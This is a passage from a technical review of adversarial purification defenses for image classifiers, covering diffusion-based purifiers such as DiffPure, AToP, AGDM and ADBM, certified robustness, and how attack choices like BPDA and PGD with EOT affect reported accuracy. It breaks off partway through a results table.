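where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.5 requires $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 2$, so about 97.7% of the copies have to be classified correctly. A classifier that goes from 90% to 98% on some image gains nothing in clean accuracy, because it was already winning the vote. But it can now certify that image at 0.5.

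Fine-tuning also made up for having less training data. The ViT was trained on a much larger collection of photographs, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its lead to better handling of the way noising and denoising change the images. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, matched or beat the original ViT at every nonzero length in the table.

No stronger attack can lower this accuracy, because it is certified. None of the robust accuracies reported for DiffPure have this guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only small perturbations. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound allows 8.

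A defender can also reduce the mismatch by changing the purifier. One-step denoising leaves images blurry. When Carlini and colleagues switched to a deterministic sampler that calls the diffusion network 35 times, the original Wide-ResNet's accuracy at a noise level of 0.5 rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. Fine-tuning the classifier on one-step images at the same noise level raised its accuracy from 65.8% to 74.5%. The first pair of figures is an average over five runs and the second comes from votes, but the gains are nearly equal, so fine-tuning may work partly by adapting the classifier to blur. Unlike fine-tuning, which adds no prediction time, the sampler adds 34 network calls to each prediction.

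Heavy noise also causes what Carlini and colleagues call hallucination, where the diffusion model fills in details that belong to a different class. If a frog comes out as a deer but keeps the label "frog", fine-tuning on that image teaches the classifier a mistake. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes FT-CADIS, which uses the likelihood of each denoised image to estimate whether it is hallucinated, and fine-tunes only on images that it estimates are not. Unlike clean fine-tuning, it combines the ordinary classification loss with an adversarial one. The filter may also discard images that are merely difficult, from which the classifier has most to learn.

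### Adversarial training behind a purifier

The AToP paper credits *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) with putting a fixed purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. ME-Net drops pixels from the image at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table with missing entries by assuming that a few broad patterns explain most of it. Yang and colleagues argue that this destroys the fine structure of an attack and strengthens the overall structure of the picture, which people mostly rely on to recognize things. On four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they report that ME-Net resists both black-box and white-box attacks better than earlier defenses.

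*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) soon undermined the claim by re-evaluating a series of published defenses with attacks adapted to each. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists ME-Net among the randomized defenses whose original evaluations were too weak and which Tramèr's group found ineffective. When such a defense also uses adversarial training, even accuracy under a good attack doesn't show how much the purifier contributes, unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same classifier trained without the purifier.

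Training through a purifier also has the same problems as attacking through one. Full adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum in its objective, and the classifier learns to resist only the perturbations this attack finds. BPDA is a much weaker attack on DiffPure than one that takes gradients through the purifier, so training with it would rarely include the perturbations that do most of the damage. Developers may be tempted to use it anyway because it needs about a third as many passes as exact gradients. If they also tested the classifier with BPDA, they would see no sign of this weakness.

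Ryu and Choi (2022) went further and trained the purifier and classifier together. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar, 2023) suggests doing this with a diffusion model as future work. Training a robust classifier can be difficult even without a purifier. In that paper's experiments on microscope images of lymph nodes, only one of seven architectures learned anything under adversarial training, and the others ended up guessing.

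### The objection from invariance

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection to training a classifier on preprocessed images. A randomized defense $t$ lowers accuracy unless the classifier gets used to it, so developers usually fine-tune the classifier on the defense's outputs. In a companion post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they argue that this teaches the classifier to ignore the preprocessing. In the extreme case the classifier $F$ is invariant, meaning that

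$$F(t(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every random draw}$$

An attack that works on $F$ then works on the defended system too, and the defense does nothing.

A one-dimensional example illustrates this. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is normally distributed around $y$ with variance 1. The best classifier reports the sign of $x$. The attacker may shift $x$ by up to 1, and the defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1. Refitting the classifier moves its boundary from 0 to 1 to allow for the added mean. A majority vote over many draws then averages out the randomness and restores the original classifier. The first two columns give the accuracies from the paper's appendix, in percent, and the third is their product.

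| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still right under attack, of inputs right before it | Right under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Random shift, classifier refitted | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the middle column and prove that it falls steadily as the classifier becomes more invariant. By that measure, the defense raises robust accuracy by 11 points and training lowers it by the same amount. But robust accuracy usually means the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, which is 50% at every stage. The defense seemed to help only because it made the classifier wrong on many inputs before the attack, and the middle column excludes those inputs.

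Even in this simple model, whether training harms robust accuracy depends on the size of the attack. Robust accuracy stays at 50% only when the attack has size 1. With an attack of size 0.5, the same formulas give 60.9% for the unchanged classifier behind the random shift, 63.8% after refitting and 69.1% with the vote, so training increases robust accuracy. With an attack of size 1.5, the figures are 39.1%, 36.2% and 30.9%, so training reduces it.

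The experimental results depend just as much on the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and attacked a classifier before and after training it on noisy images. The attack tried to make the classifier assign images to one chosen class, using perturbations of at most 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Noise level | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
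|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

The attacks succeed more often after training, as the argument predicts. But before training, the classifier's clean accuracy was between 10% and 15%, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Such a classifier resists a targeted attack because its predictions have little to do with the image. At a noise level of 0.25, its robust accuracy before training can't have exceeded 14.7%. After training, at least 48% of all images were classified correctly before the attack and did not end up in the attacker's chosen class. Some of these may have moved to another wrong class, but overall robustness very probably increased.

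Their test of BaRT is harder to dismiss. This defense applies a random sequence of transformations, such as blurring, swirling and reducing the number of colors. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image, leaving the system with almost no robustness by any definition. The same attack had succeeded less often before fine-tuning. However, it was fairly weak, with 200 steps and no averaging over random draws, and according to the appendix, training on noisy images smooths the gradient. Fine-tuning may therefore have exposed an existing weakness by giving the attack a clearer gradient to follow.

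The invariance argument also compares the defended system with the retrained classifier $F'$, when it should compare it with the classifier before training. If $F'$ is invariant to the preprocessing $t$, then $R(F' \circ t) = R(F')$, the same identity that held for the anti-adversary defense. A defender could therefore remove the preprocessing from $F'$ without loss, but $F'$ may still be more robust than the original classifier. Learning to make consistent predictions under noise can itself make a classifier robust, and randomized smoothing, the method behind Carlini and colleagues' certificates, depends on this. Gao and colleagues accept smoothing as an exception.

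### Does the objection apply to diffusion purifiers?

Gao and colleagues expect the same pattern in DiffPure, but without retraining. In their appendix, they argue that adding noise reduces invariance and the reverse process restores it. If the reverse process were perfect, attacking the whole system would be equivalent to attacking the classifier alone, they argue, and DiffPure would add no robustness. They could not test this because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They did warn that the attack in DiffPure's original evaluation used too few steps and samples.

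Later attacks showed that this warning was right, but the larger prediction has not come true so far. The strongest of the comparable attacks left 45.83% robust accuracy with a standard classifier, which would have almost none without purification.

Gao and colleagues' definition of invariance covers every input, including attacked ones, so a perfect reverse process in their sense would return $x + \delta$ when given $x + \delta$, whereas a purifier is supposed to return $x$. A purifier should preserve the classifier's answer on clean images and change it on attacked ones, and the invariance argument doesn't rule this out. Gao and colleagues say that future defenses could work if "the variance only applies to adversarial inputs". A process that only adds noise treats both kinds of input alike, but a diffusion model has learned what ordinary images look like, so it can treat them differently,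 though imperfectly.

Ankile and colleagues' lymph-node experiment separates the effects of adding noise and removing it. Their classifier was right on 87% of clean images and 6% of images attacked at 2/255. Adding noise alone changed these figures to 66% and 58%. Denoising the noised images with a diffusion model brought clean accuracy close to the original and raised robust accuracy to 75%. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, roughly 88% were still classified correctly after it with noise alone, and 86% with denoising. By Gao and colleagues' measure, restoring invariance therefore barely reduced robustness, while the share of all images classified correctly under attack rose by 17 points. Ankile and colleagues call their attacks adaptive but don't describe gradients through the purifier, so 75% is probably too high.

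The certificates are stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on a diffusion model's outputs, and its provable robustness increased. If the objection applied in full, fine-tuning should have destroyed the classifier's protection. Their result is for a one-step denoiser, with votes over 100,000 copies of each image and small $\ell_2$ perturbations. DiffPure classifies a single copy, so fine-tuning might affect it differently at 8/255. One could test this by fine-tuning a standard classifier on DiffPure's outputs and running PGD with full gradients against the system before and after.

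The objection applies less to full adversarial training. Clean fine-tuning rewards the classifier for consistent predictions on purified clean images, not for robustness to attack, so robustness could fall without raising the training loss. When adversarial training computes attacks through the purifier, any drop in robustness raises the loss, provided the attacks are strong enough to expose it.

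## Training the purifier on the classifier's errors

Developers can also freeze the classifier and train the purifier. A purifier trained only on clean images learns to produce realistic pictures, but it may turn a frog into a realistic deer. A classification loss on attacked inputs penalizes this mistake. AToP trains the whole purifier with such a loss. AGDM, a later method by some of the same researchers, trains a separate network to guide a diffusion model, using a classification loss on clean images and a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack.

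### How AToP works

AToP processes an image in three stages. A random transform $t$ damages it, a purifier $g$ repairs it, and the frozen classifier $f$ labels the result. Lin and colleagues tried three transforms:

- *Masking* blanks out a random quarter of the image in small square patches, 4 × 4 pixels each on CIFAR-10.
- *Noise and masking* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 before blanking out the patches.
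- *Full replacement* makes four masked copies of the noisy image, whose blank patches together cover all of it, and keeps only the pixels that the purifier filled in.

If $m_i$ is a mask that is 0 on the blank patches and 1 elsewhere, and $\eta$ is the noise, full replacement produces

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (1 - m_i) \odot g\big(m_i \odot (x + \eta)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. No input pixel reaches the classifier directly, although the purifier still sees the surroundings of every patch it fills.

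The experiments use two purifiers, DeepFill, which is a GAN that fills in missing parts of pictures, and a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild pictures from damaged copies. Neither is a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues tried a diffusion model first. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. At those rates, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take five days with the diffusion model and 52 minutes with the GAN.

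For the GAN, the training loss on an attacked image $x' = x + \delta$ is

$$L_g = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(x')] - \mathbb{E}[D(g(t(x')))] + \mathbb{E}\,\|x' - g(t(x'))\|_1}_{\text{realism and reconstruction}} + \; 0.1 \max_{\delta}\, L\big(f(g(t(x + \delta))),\, y\big)$$

$D$ is the GAN's discriminator, which learns to tell purified images from real ones. The last term is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, and its gradient updates only the purifier.

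The reconstruction term compares the purifier's output with the attacked image $x'$ rather than the clean image $x$. As written, it rewards the purifier for reproducing the perturbation, and only the classification term discourages this. Lin and colleagues intend the purifier to keep only as much of the perturbation as the classifier can tolerate. AToP therefore cleans an image in a looser sense than DiffPure does.

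The formula also requires the worst perturbation against the full system, but the experiments approximate it with single-step FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used many steps for the same purpose because a network can learn to resist one-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to multi-step ones.

### What the training gains

The main results use AutoAttack with EOT on 512 test images and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The table gives robust accuracy in percent before and after AToP training.

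| Purifier | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 44.73 → 59.18 | 45.12 → 65.43 | 38.48 → 40.23 |
| GAN | 59.57 → 72.85 | 63.69 → 80.47 | 38.89 → 43.55 |

The CIFAR-10 gains are large, between 13 and 20 points. On CIFAR-100 the autoencoder gained only nine images out of 512, which could be chance.

With the GAN, AToP also scored higher than DiffPure's published 70.64% and the 65.24% of the best robust classifier with the same architecture and no extra data. The lead over DiffPure is about 11 images. Better attacks had already lowered DiffPure's accuracy by far more than that, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AToP would rank under those attacks.

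The paper also reports about 84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but this figure isn't comparable to the 72.85%. It comes from an ablation that used a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18, and the BPDA attack, which doesn't use the purifier's gradient.

A more useful ablation uses PGD with EOT, as Lee and Kim recommend, with an $\ell_2$ bound of 1.0 and 20 attack steps. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. All figures are percentages, shown before and after training.

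| Transform | Clean | Robust | Still right, of images right before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 93.36 → 93.36 | 15.04 → 22.46 | 16 → 24 |
| Noise and masking | 84.18 → 90.04 | 63.09 → 68.75 | 75 → 76 |
| Full replacement | 75.98 → 80.02 | 26.17 → 41.60 | 34 → 52 |

The main results use the noise and masking transform. With it, training raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and robust accuracy by 5.7 points. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack barely changed, so in this test the purifier became better at restoring recognizable images but not noticeably better at resisting attacks.

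That can't explain the whole gain under AutoAttack. After training, 80% of the images that the WideResNet classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack. The untrained purifier would have matched that rate only if its clean accuracy had been about 74%, but its clean accuracy with the ResNet-18 was 84%. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the purifier with the same classification loss on clean images only, which gave the best clean accuracy. Training on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy, so the attacks contribute something.

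Full replacement did surprisingly badly under PGD with EOT. Lin and colleagues observed that it turns a clean image and its attacked copy into nearly identical pictures, and took this as confirmation that almost none of the perturbation remained. Under BPDA, the untrained purifier scored 70.70% with full replacement and 70.90% with noise and masking. Under PGD with EOT, full replacement scored 37 points lower than noise and masking. The two tests use different bounds, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that BPDA missed a weakness in full replacement, which doesn't stop an attacker who can influence the pixels the network generates.

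The PGD test is reassuring only about $\ell_2$ attacks. At 8/255, PGD can be much stronger than AutoAttack. Lin, Tao and colleagues list figures for DiffPure in which accuracy is about 24 points lower under PGD with EOT than under AutoAttack. *Towards Better Adversarial Purification via Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training* (2024) calls AutoAttack's results on diffusion purifiers questionable and recommends PGD. AToP's purifiers aren't diffusion models, but they also add random noise, which is the suspected cause of AutoAttack's unreliable results. If the PGD test used BPDA for its gradients, as the rest of the ablation did, even the $\ell_2$ figures are too high.

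A proper retest at 8/255 would take little compute. The GAN, with noise and masking, purifies an image in a single pass, so 200 attack steps with 20 EOT samples need 4,000 forward passes, a hundredth of what DiffPure requires. Exact gradients also fit in memory without special measures. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks once the gradients are accurate, which is a reason to treat 72.85% as provisional.

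### AGDM trains a guide for the diffusion model

Lin, Tao and colleagues avoid the 144-minute problem by leaving the diffusion model alone. Their method, the adversarial guided diffusion model (AGDM), adds a separately trained guide $f_\phi$ to DiffPure's reverse process. Without guidance, a reverse step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, both set by the diffusion model. AGDM moves the mean:

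$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\big[\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t) - \nabla_{x_t} D\big(f_\phi(x'),\, f_\phi(x_t)\big)\big],\; \Sigma\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked input, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, and $s$ is the strength of the guidance, which is 1 in the experiments. The first gradient makes the guide more likely to classify the image as $y$. The true label isn't available at test time, so $y$ presumably has to be the guide's own prediction. The second gradient keeps the guide's output on $x_t$ close to its output on $x'$.

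The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. It treats the label and the attacked image as independent once $x_t$ is known, models the probability of $x'$ given $x_t$ as $\exp(-D)$, and replaces the logarithms with linear approximations around $\mu$. The independence assumption is doubtful because $x'$ is less noisy than $x_t$ and so usually contains more information about the label. Lin, Tao and colleagues call the exponential form heuristic, and the support for the method comes from its results.

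GDMP compares the image with the input pixel by pixel, whereas AGDM compares the outputs of a guide network trained to change its output as little as possible when its input is perturbed. In the guide's training loss, the penalty for changes under attack has a weight of 6, and raising that weight improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The loss as written contains no noised images, although the guide has to process them at every reverse step.

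*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) guides purification with a classifier that has not had this robust training. The table compares the kinds of guidance by robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, using figures that Lin, Tao and colleagues list.

| Guidance | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
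| None (DiffPure) | 70.64 | 46.84 |
| Pixel similarity (GDMP) | 71.18 | 24.06 |
| Standard classifier | 73.05 | – |
| Robust guide (AGDM) | 78.12 | 64.06 |

The robust guide adds 17 points to DiffPure's accuracy under PGD, while clean accuracy stays about the same at 90.42%. The PGD results don't include a guide without adversarial training, so the gain could come from having any classifier as a guide or from the guide's adversarial training. Only the AutoAttack test compares the two kinds of guide, and there the robust one scores five points higher. AGDM also used less noise in the AutoAttack test than in the PGD test, so its two scores come from slightly different purifiers.

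The PGD figure may still be too high. The attack follows Lee and Kim's protocol, and *ADBM* points out that their surrogate process doesn't compute the full gradient. Guidance also makes robustness harder to measure. The attacked image enters the formula at every reverse step through $f_\phi(x')$, without any noise on it, so an attacker who changes the guide's output can push the whole reverse process in the wrong direction. To exploit this, the attack has to differentiate through that path, including the guidance gradient itself. Omitting such second derivatives badly inflated the scores of other guided purifiers. A retest would take a lot of computing, since one attack on 512 images took almost 14 hours on four A5000 graphics cards.

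Even at face value, 64.06% doesn't put AGDM ahead of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Three robust classifiers of the same architecture scored between 64.95% and 66.01% under PGD, with no purifier. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, AGDM reached 66.41%, while three robust classifiers scored between 68.66% and 69.97%. Lin, Tao and colleagues reply that a defense should be judged by its worse result under the two attacks, and that AGDM then leads the robust classifiers in their chart. The principle is right, but their own tables include two robust classifiers that scored 70.69% and 71.07% under AutoAttack. They set these two apart because the classifiers were trained on synthetic images, which is a weak reason to exclude them here, since AGDM runs an image generator on every input.

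The result on ImageNet is better. Under PGD with EOT at 4/255, AGDM had a robust accuracy of 45.90%, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best robust classifier. Its clean accuracy was 68.75%, about three points below DiffPure's but five above the robust classifier's. If AGDM still leads when attacked with stronger gradients, then purification and adversarial training work better together here than either does alone.

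### Does training on one attack cost generality?

Both groups claim that their training improves robustness to known attacks without losing purification's advantage against unseen ones. They tested this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in the same comparison Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure. The $\ell_p$ columns show results under AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages.

| Defense | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
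|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| AToP | 89.1 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 56.4 |
| AGDM | 89.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 59.4 |

Neither trained system collapses on warped images as a robust classifier does. The table also gives a fair before-and-after test of AGDM, which used DiffPure's settings and differs mainly by adding the guide. The guide added about 8 points under each of the two pixel bounds and 4.4 under StAdv. This looks like partial specialization, since the gain was smaller on the less familiar threat.

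The table doesn't show whether training made AToP's purifier less general, because it compares AToP with DiffPure, a different purifier, and not with the same GAN before training. The earlier table makes that comparison for $\ell_2$ attacks, where training on FGSM examples raised the GAN's accuracy from 63.69% to 80.47%. However, adversarial training of a classifier also carries over between pixel bounds to some extent. The ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 19.2% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks but only 4.8% under StAdv, which warps images. StAdv is the harder test, and the paper has no StAdv result for the GAN before this training.

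Lin and colleagues argue that the random transforms keep the purifier from overfitting to one attack, and their ablation supports this. With masking alone, the trained purifier scored 91.99% under FGSM, the attack used in its training, but only 36.72% under 20-step PGD, so it had learned to defeat mainly single-step attacks. With added noise, the same training gave 89.84% and 84.57%. These tests used BPDA, so the scores are too high, but the difference under PGD is large.

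Noise also accounts for most of the improvement in robust accuracy. In the $\ell_2$ test with PGD and EOT, adding noise to the masking raised the untrained purifier's robust accuracy by 48 points, from 15.04% to 63.09%. Training then added fewer than 6 points. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise raised the untrained purifier from 0% to 77.54% under the weaker BPDA attack, and training brought it to 82.03%. Any generality AToP has probably comes mainly from the noise, which doesn't depend on the type of attack. DiffPure also adds noise, but without any adversarial training.

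### The longer-network objection

One can object that AToP is ordinary adversarial training under another name. Write the transform, purifier and classifier as a single network $h = f \circ g \circ t$. The classification part of AToP's objective is then

$$\min_{\theta_g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(h(x + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

This is the adversarial training formula of Mądry and colleagues, applied to a longer network whose last layers are frozen. On this view, calling the early layers a purifier doesn't give them the properties of purification. We should expect the usual behavior of adversarial training, including specialization to the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, and we shouldn't expect the purifier to work equally well with another classifier.

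The realism and reconstruction terms are supposed to prevent this by making the purifier produce a faithful picture, but they may not constrain it much. A standard classifier changes its answer in response to perturbations too small to see, and a purifier can use the same sensitivity to push the answer toward the right class. Suppose the reconstruction term averages the absolute error over pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8 brightness steps then adds about 0.031 to the loss. If the classifier assigned equal probability to ten classes, its loss was about 2.3, and correcting it saves up to $0.1 \times 2.3 = 0.23$, so training would favor the hidden hint.

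To add the right hint, the purifier has to work out the class from the damaged image, so it does part of the classifying itself. The appendix to the AToP paper gives some evidence of this. Lin and colleagues compared purified images before and after training and found that AToP suppresses perturbations but also "introduces some additional information to improve classification accuracy."

Whether this disqualifies the purifier depends on what a purifier is for. Chen and Lu define a purifier by its effect on the classifier's predictions. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x_a$, a purifier $P$ should give $c(P(x_a)) = c(x)$ and $c(P(x)) = c(x)$, where $c$ is the classifier. A purifier that adds helpful hints meets this definition. If the system stays accurate under a strong attack, the user has no reason to object to the hints.

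The objection is more serious for the claims about generality and reuse, though AToP's results so far only partly fit it. The purifier specialized in FGSM when there was no noise, as the objection implies, but not when noise was added. With noise, clean accuracy also rose during training, whereas adversarial training of a classifier normally lowers it. But this rise recovered accuracy lost to the transform. In the ResNet-50 comparison, AToP's clean accuracy of 89.1% is still well below the undefended classifier's 94.8%, so the paper's description of clean accuracy as roughly unchanged is generous.

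An easy way to test whether the purifier can be reused would be to train it through one classifier and place it in front of another with a different architecture. The published tables pair each purifier with only one classifier. A failure would show that the purifier had adapted to the first network's weaknesses. Success would be harder to interpret, since perturbations that fool one network often fool others, and hints that the purifier adds for one classifier could likewise help another. Another useful test would be to adversarially train a single network as large as the purifier and classifier together, with the same noise at its input. If it did as well as AToP, the separate purifier would offer convenience but no extra robustness.

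This form of the objection doesn't apply to AGDM, because the final classifier isn't used to train the guide. But the guide is an adversarially trained classifier, and it runs on the attacked image at every reverse step. A defender could skip the diffusion model and classify the image with the guide alone, which takes one network pass. AGDM should therefore be compared with its guide alone, but the published tables don't include the guide's accuracy. If it is close to that of the robust classifiers in the PGD test, around 65%, the diffusion process on CIFAR-10 adds a great deal of computation and no robustness.

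## Fine-tuning the diffusion model on adversarial noise

AToP and AGDM both avoid training the diffusion model, because running its reverse process for every training image takes too long. But developers don't run the reverse process when they train an ordinary diffusion model. In each training step, they add a random amount of noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise:

$$L_d = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2$$

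Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha_t$ the $\alpha(t)$ in DiffPure's formula. The estimate takes a single network call, so developers can add an attack to the noised picture and train the network to remove that too with fairly little compute per step. Two methods from 2024, ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) and ADDT (adversarial denoising diffusion training), do this in different ways.

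Fine-tuning on adversarial noise can work because the noise DiffPure adds doesn't hide a full 8/255 attack, so the model still has a signal to learn from. An ordinary diffusion model never had to learn to detect such an attack.

### ADBM's path from the attacked image to the clean one

ADBM starts the noising process from the attacked image $x_0 + \epsilon_a$, where $\epsilon_a$ is the attack:

$$x_t^a = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x_0 + \epsilon_a) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

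Noising stops at time $T$, which is DiffPure's $t^*$. The reverse process has to start from $x_T^a$, which contains the whole attack, and end at $x_0$, which contains none of it. ADBM therefore defines a path that subtracts more and more of the attack on the way back:

$$x_t^d = x_t^a - k_t\,\epsilon_a, \qquad k_0 = 1, \quad k_T = 0$$

Many choices of $k_t$ have the right end points. But $\epsilon_a$ is unavailable to the purifier at test time, so it must not appear in the formula for a reverse step, and this requirement determines $k_t$.

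The derivation is short if one divides the path by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to undo the shrinking of the picture:

$$\frac{x_t^d}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \quad c_t = 1 - \frac{k_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

$\sigma_t$ is the noise level relative to the picture, and $c_t$ is the share of the attack still present. When an ordinary diffusion model with a correct estimate of $x_0$ steps back from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, it keeps on average a fraction $\sigma_s^2/\sigma_t^2$ of whatever separates the current picture from $x_0$. The same fraction applies to the attack. The ordinary step therefore stays on the path, without any knowledge of $\epsilon_a$, if $c_s = (\sigma_s^2/\sigma_t^2)\,c_t$. Since $c_T = 1$, this gives $c_t = \sigma_t^2/\sigma_T^2$, and hence

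$$k_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right) = \sqrt{\alpha_t} - \frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}$$

*ADBM* reaches the same formula by writing out the reverse step with Bayes' rule and setting the terms that contain $\epsilon_a$ to zero.

With DiffPure's noise schedule and $T = 0.1$, $\alpha_T$ is 0.896 and $\sigma_T^2$ is 0.1157. At $t = 0.05$, $\alpha_t$ is 0.9706, so $\sigma_t^2 = 0.0294/0.9706 = 0.0303$. The share of the attack left is $0.0303/0.1157 = 0.262$, and $k_t = 0.985 \times (1 - 0.262) = 0.727$. The same calculation at two other times gives the rest of this table:

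| Time $t$ | Noise level $\sigma_t$ | Share of attack left $c_t$ | $k_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.920 |
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.262 | 0.727 |
| 0.075 | 0.256 | 0.566 | 0.420 |

During the reverse diffusion process, the adversarial perturbation shrinks in proportion to the square of the noise level. Halfway through, about half the noise remains but only about a quarter of the perturbation.

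The network's target also changes. It now has to predict everything that separates the picture from the clean original, so the training loss becomes

$$L_b = \mathbb{E}\left\|\,\frac{\alpha_T\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{(1-\alpha_T)\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_a + \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^d, t)\right\|^2$$

This is the ordinary loss with some of the attack added to both the input and the target. Developers can therefore fine-tune an existing diffusion model and use any existing reverse sampler at test time. The task is harder than it looks because, at time $T$, an 8/255 attack shifts the target for each pixel value by at most 0.18, while the noise in that target has a standard deviation of 1.

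Some other "diffusion bridge" models connect pairs of images directly, without the noise. The ADBM paper argues that training a network to turn attacked pictures into clean ones this way would collapse, because an attacked picture is so close to its original that the network could reach a very small loss by returning its input unchanged.

### How the training attacks are made

The attack has to fool the classifier after purification, but running the full purifier for each training image would bring back the old cost. ADBM uses the network's one-call estimate of the clean picture:

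$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t^d - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t^d, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

A frozen classifier labels $\hat{x}_0$, and PGD adjusts $\epsilon_a$ to raise the classification loss, taking three steps of 8/255 each within an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. Each training step draws the time $t$ and the noise $\epsilon$ once and uses them for both the attack and the diffusion network's update. Redrawing them at each PGD step would require EOT.

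The classifier affects only the choice of attack. The diffusion network learns to return the clean picture, so training doesn't reward it for adding hidden signals that help the classifier, as it could with AToP's purifier.

Each fine-tuning step takes eight passes through the diffusion network: a forward and a backward pass for each of the three PGD steps, and two more for the update. By the earlier estimate, full adversarial training of a classifier behind a 100-step purifier takes 3,100 passes per image. ADBM's fine-tuning needs about 40% as much computation as the original training, if the batches are the same size, because it runs for about a tenth as many steps (30,000) but each step takes eight passes instead of two.

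An ablation on CIFAR-10 supports all three design choices. The table shows accuracy averaged over $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_1$ bound limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Training attack | Average robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DiffPure, no fine-tuning | 49.1 |
| Attack computed without the classifier | 50.1 |
| Time $t$ not fixed | 50.2 |
| Noise not fixed | 50.2 |
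| Full method | 53.5 |

Leaving out any one of the three eliminates most of the gain. Fine-tuning on adversarial noise therefore isn't enough by itself, and the attacks have to be effective against the classifier.

### What ADBM gains

The main test uses the strong attack from the same paper, which is PGD with full gradients, 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. Both purifiers sit in front of a standard WideResNet-70-16 and use five reverse steps that add no noise. The perturbation bounds are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 12 for $\ell_1$ and 1 for $\ell_2$. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations over three attacks on 512 images.

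| | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ (seen) | $\ell_1$ (unseen) | $\ell_2$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
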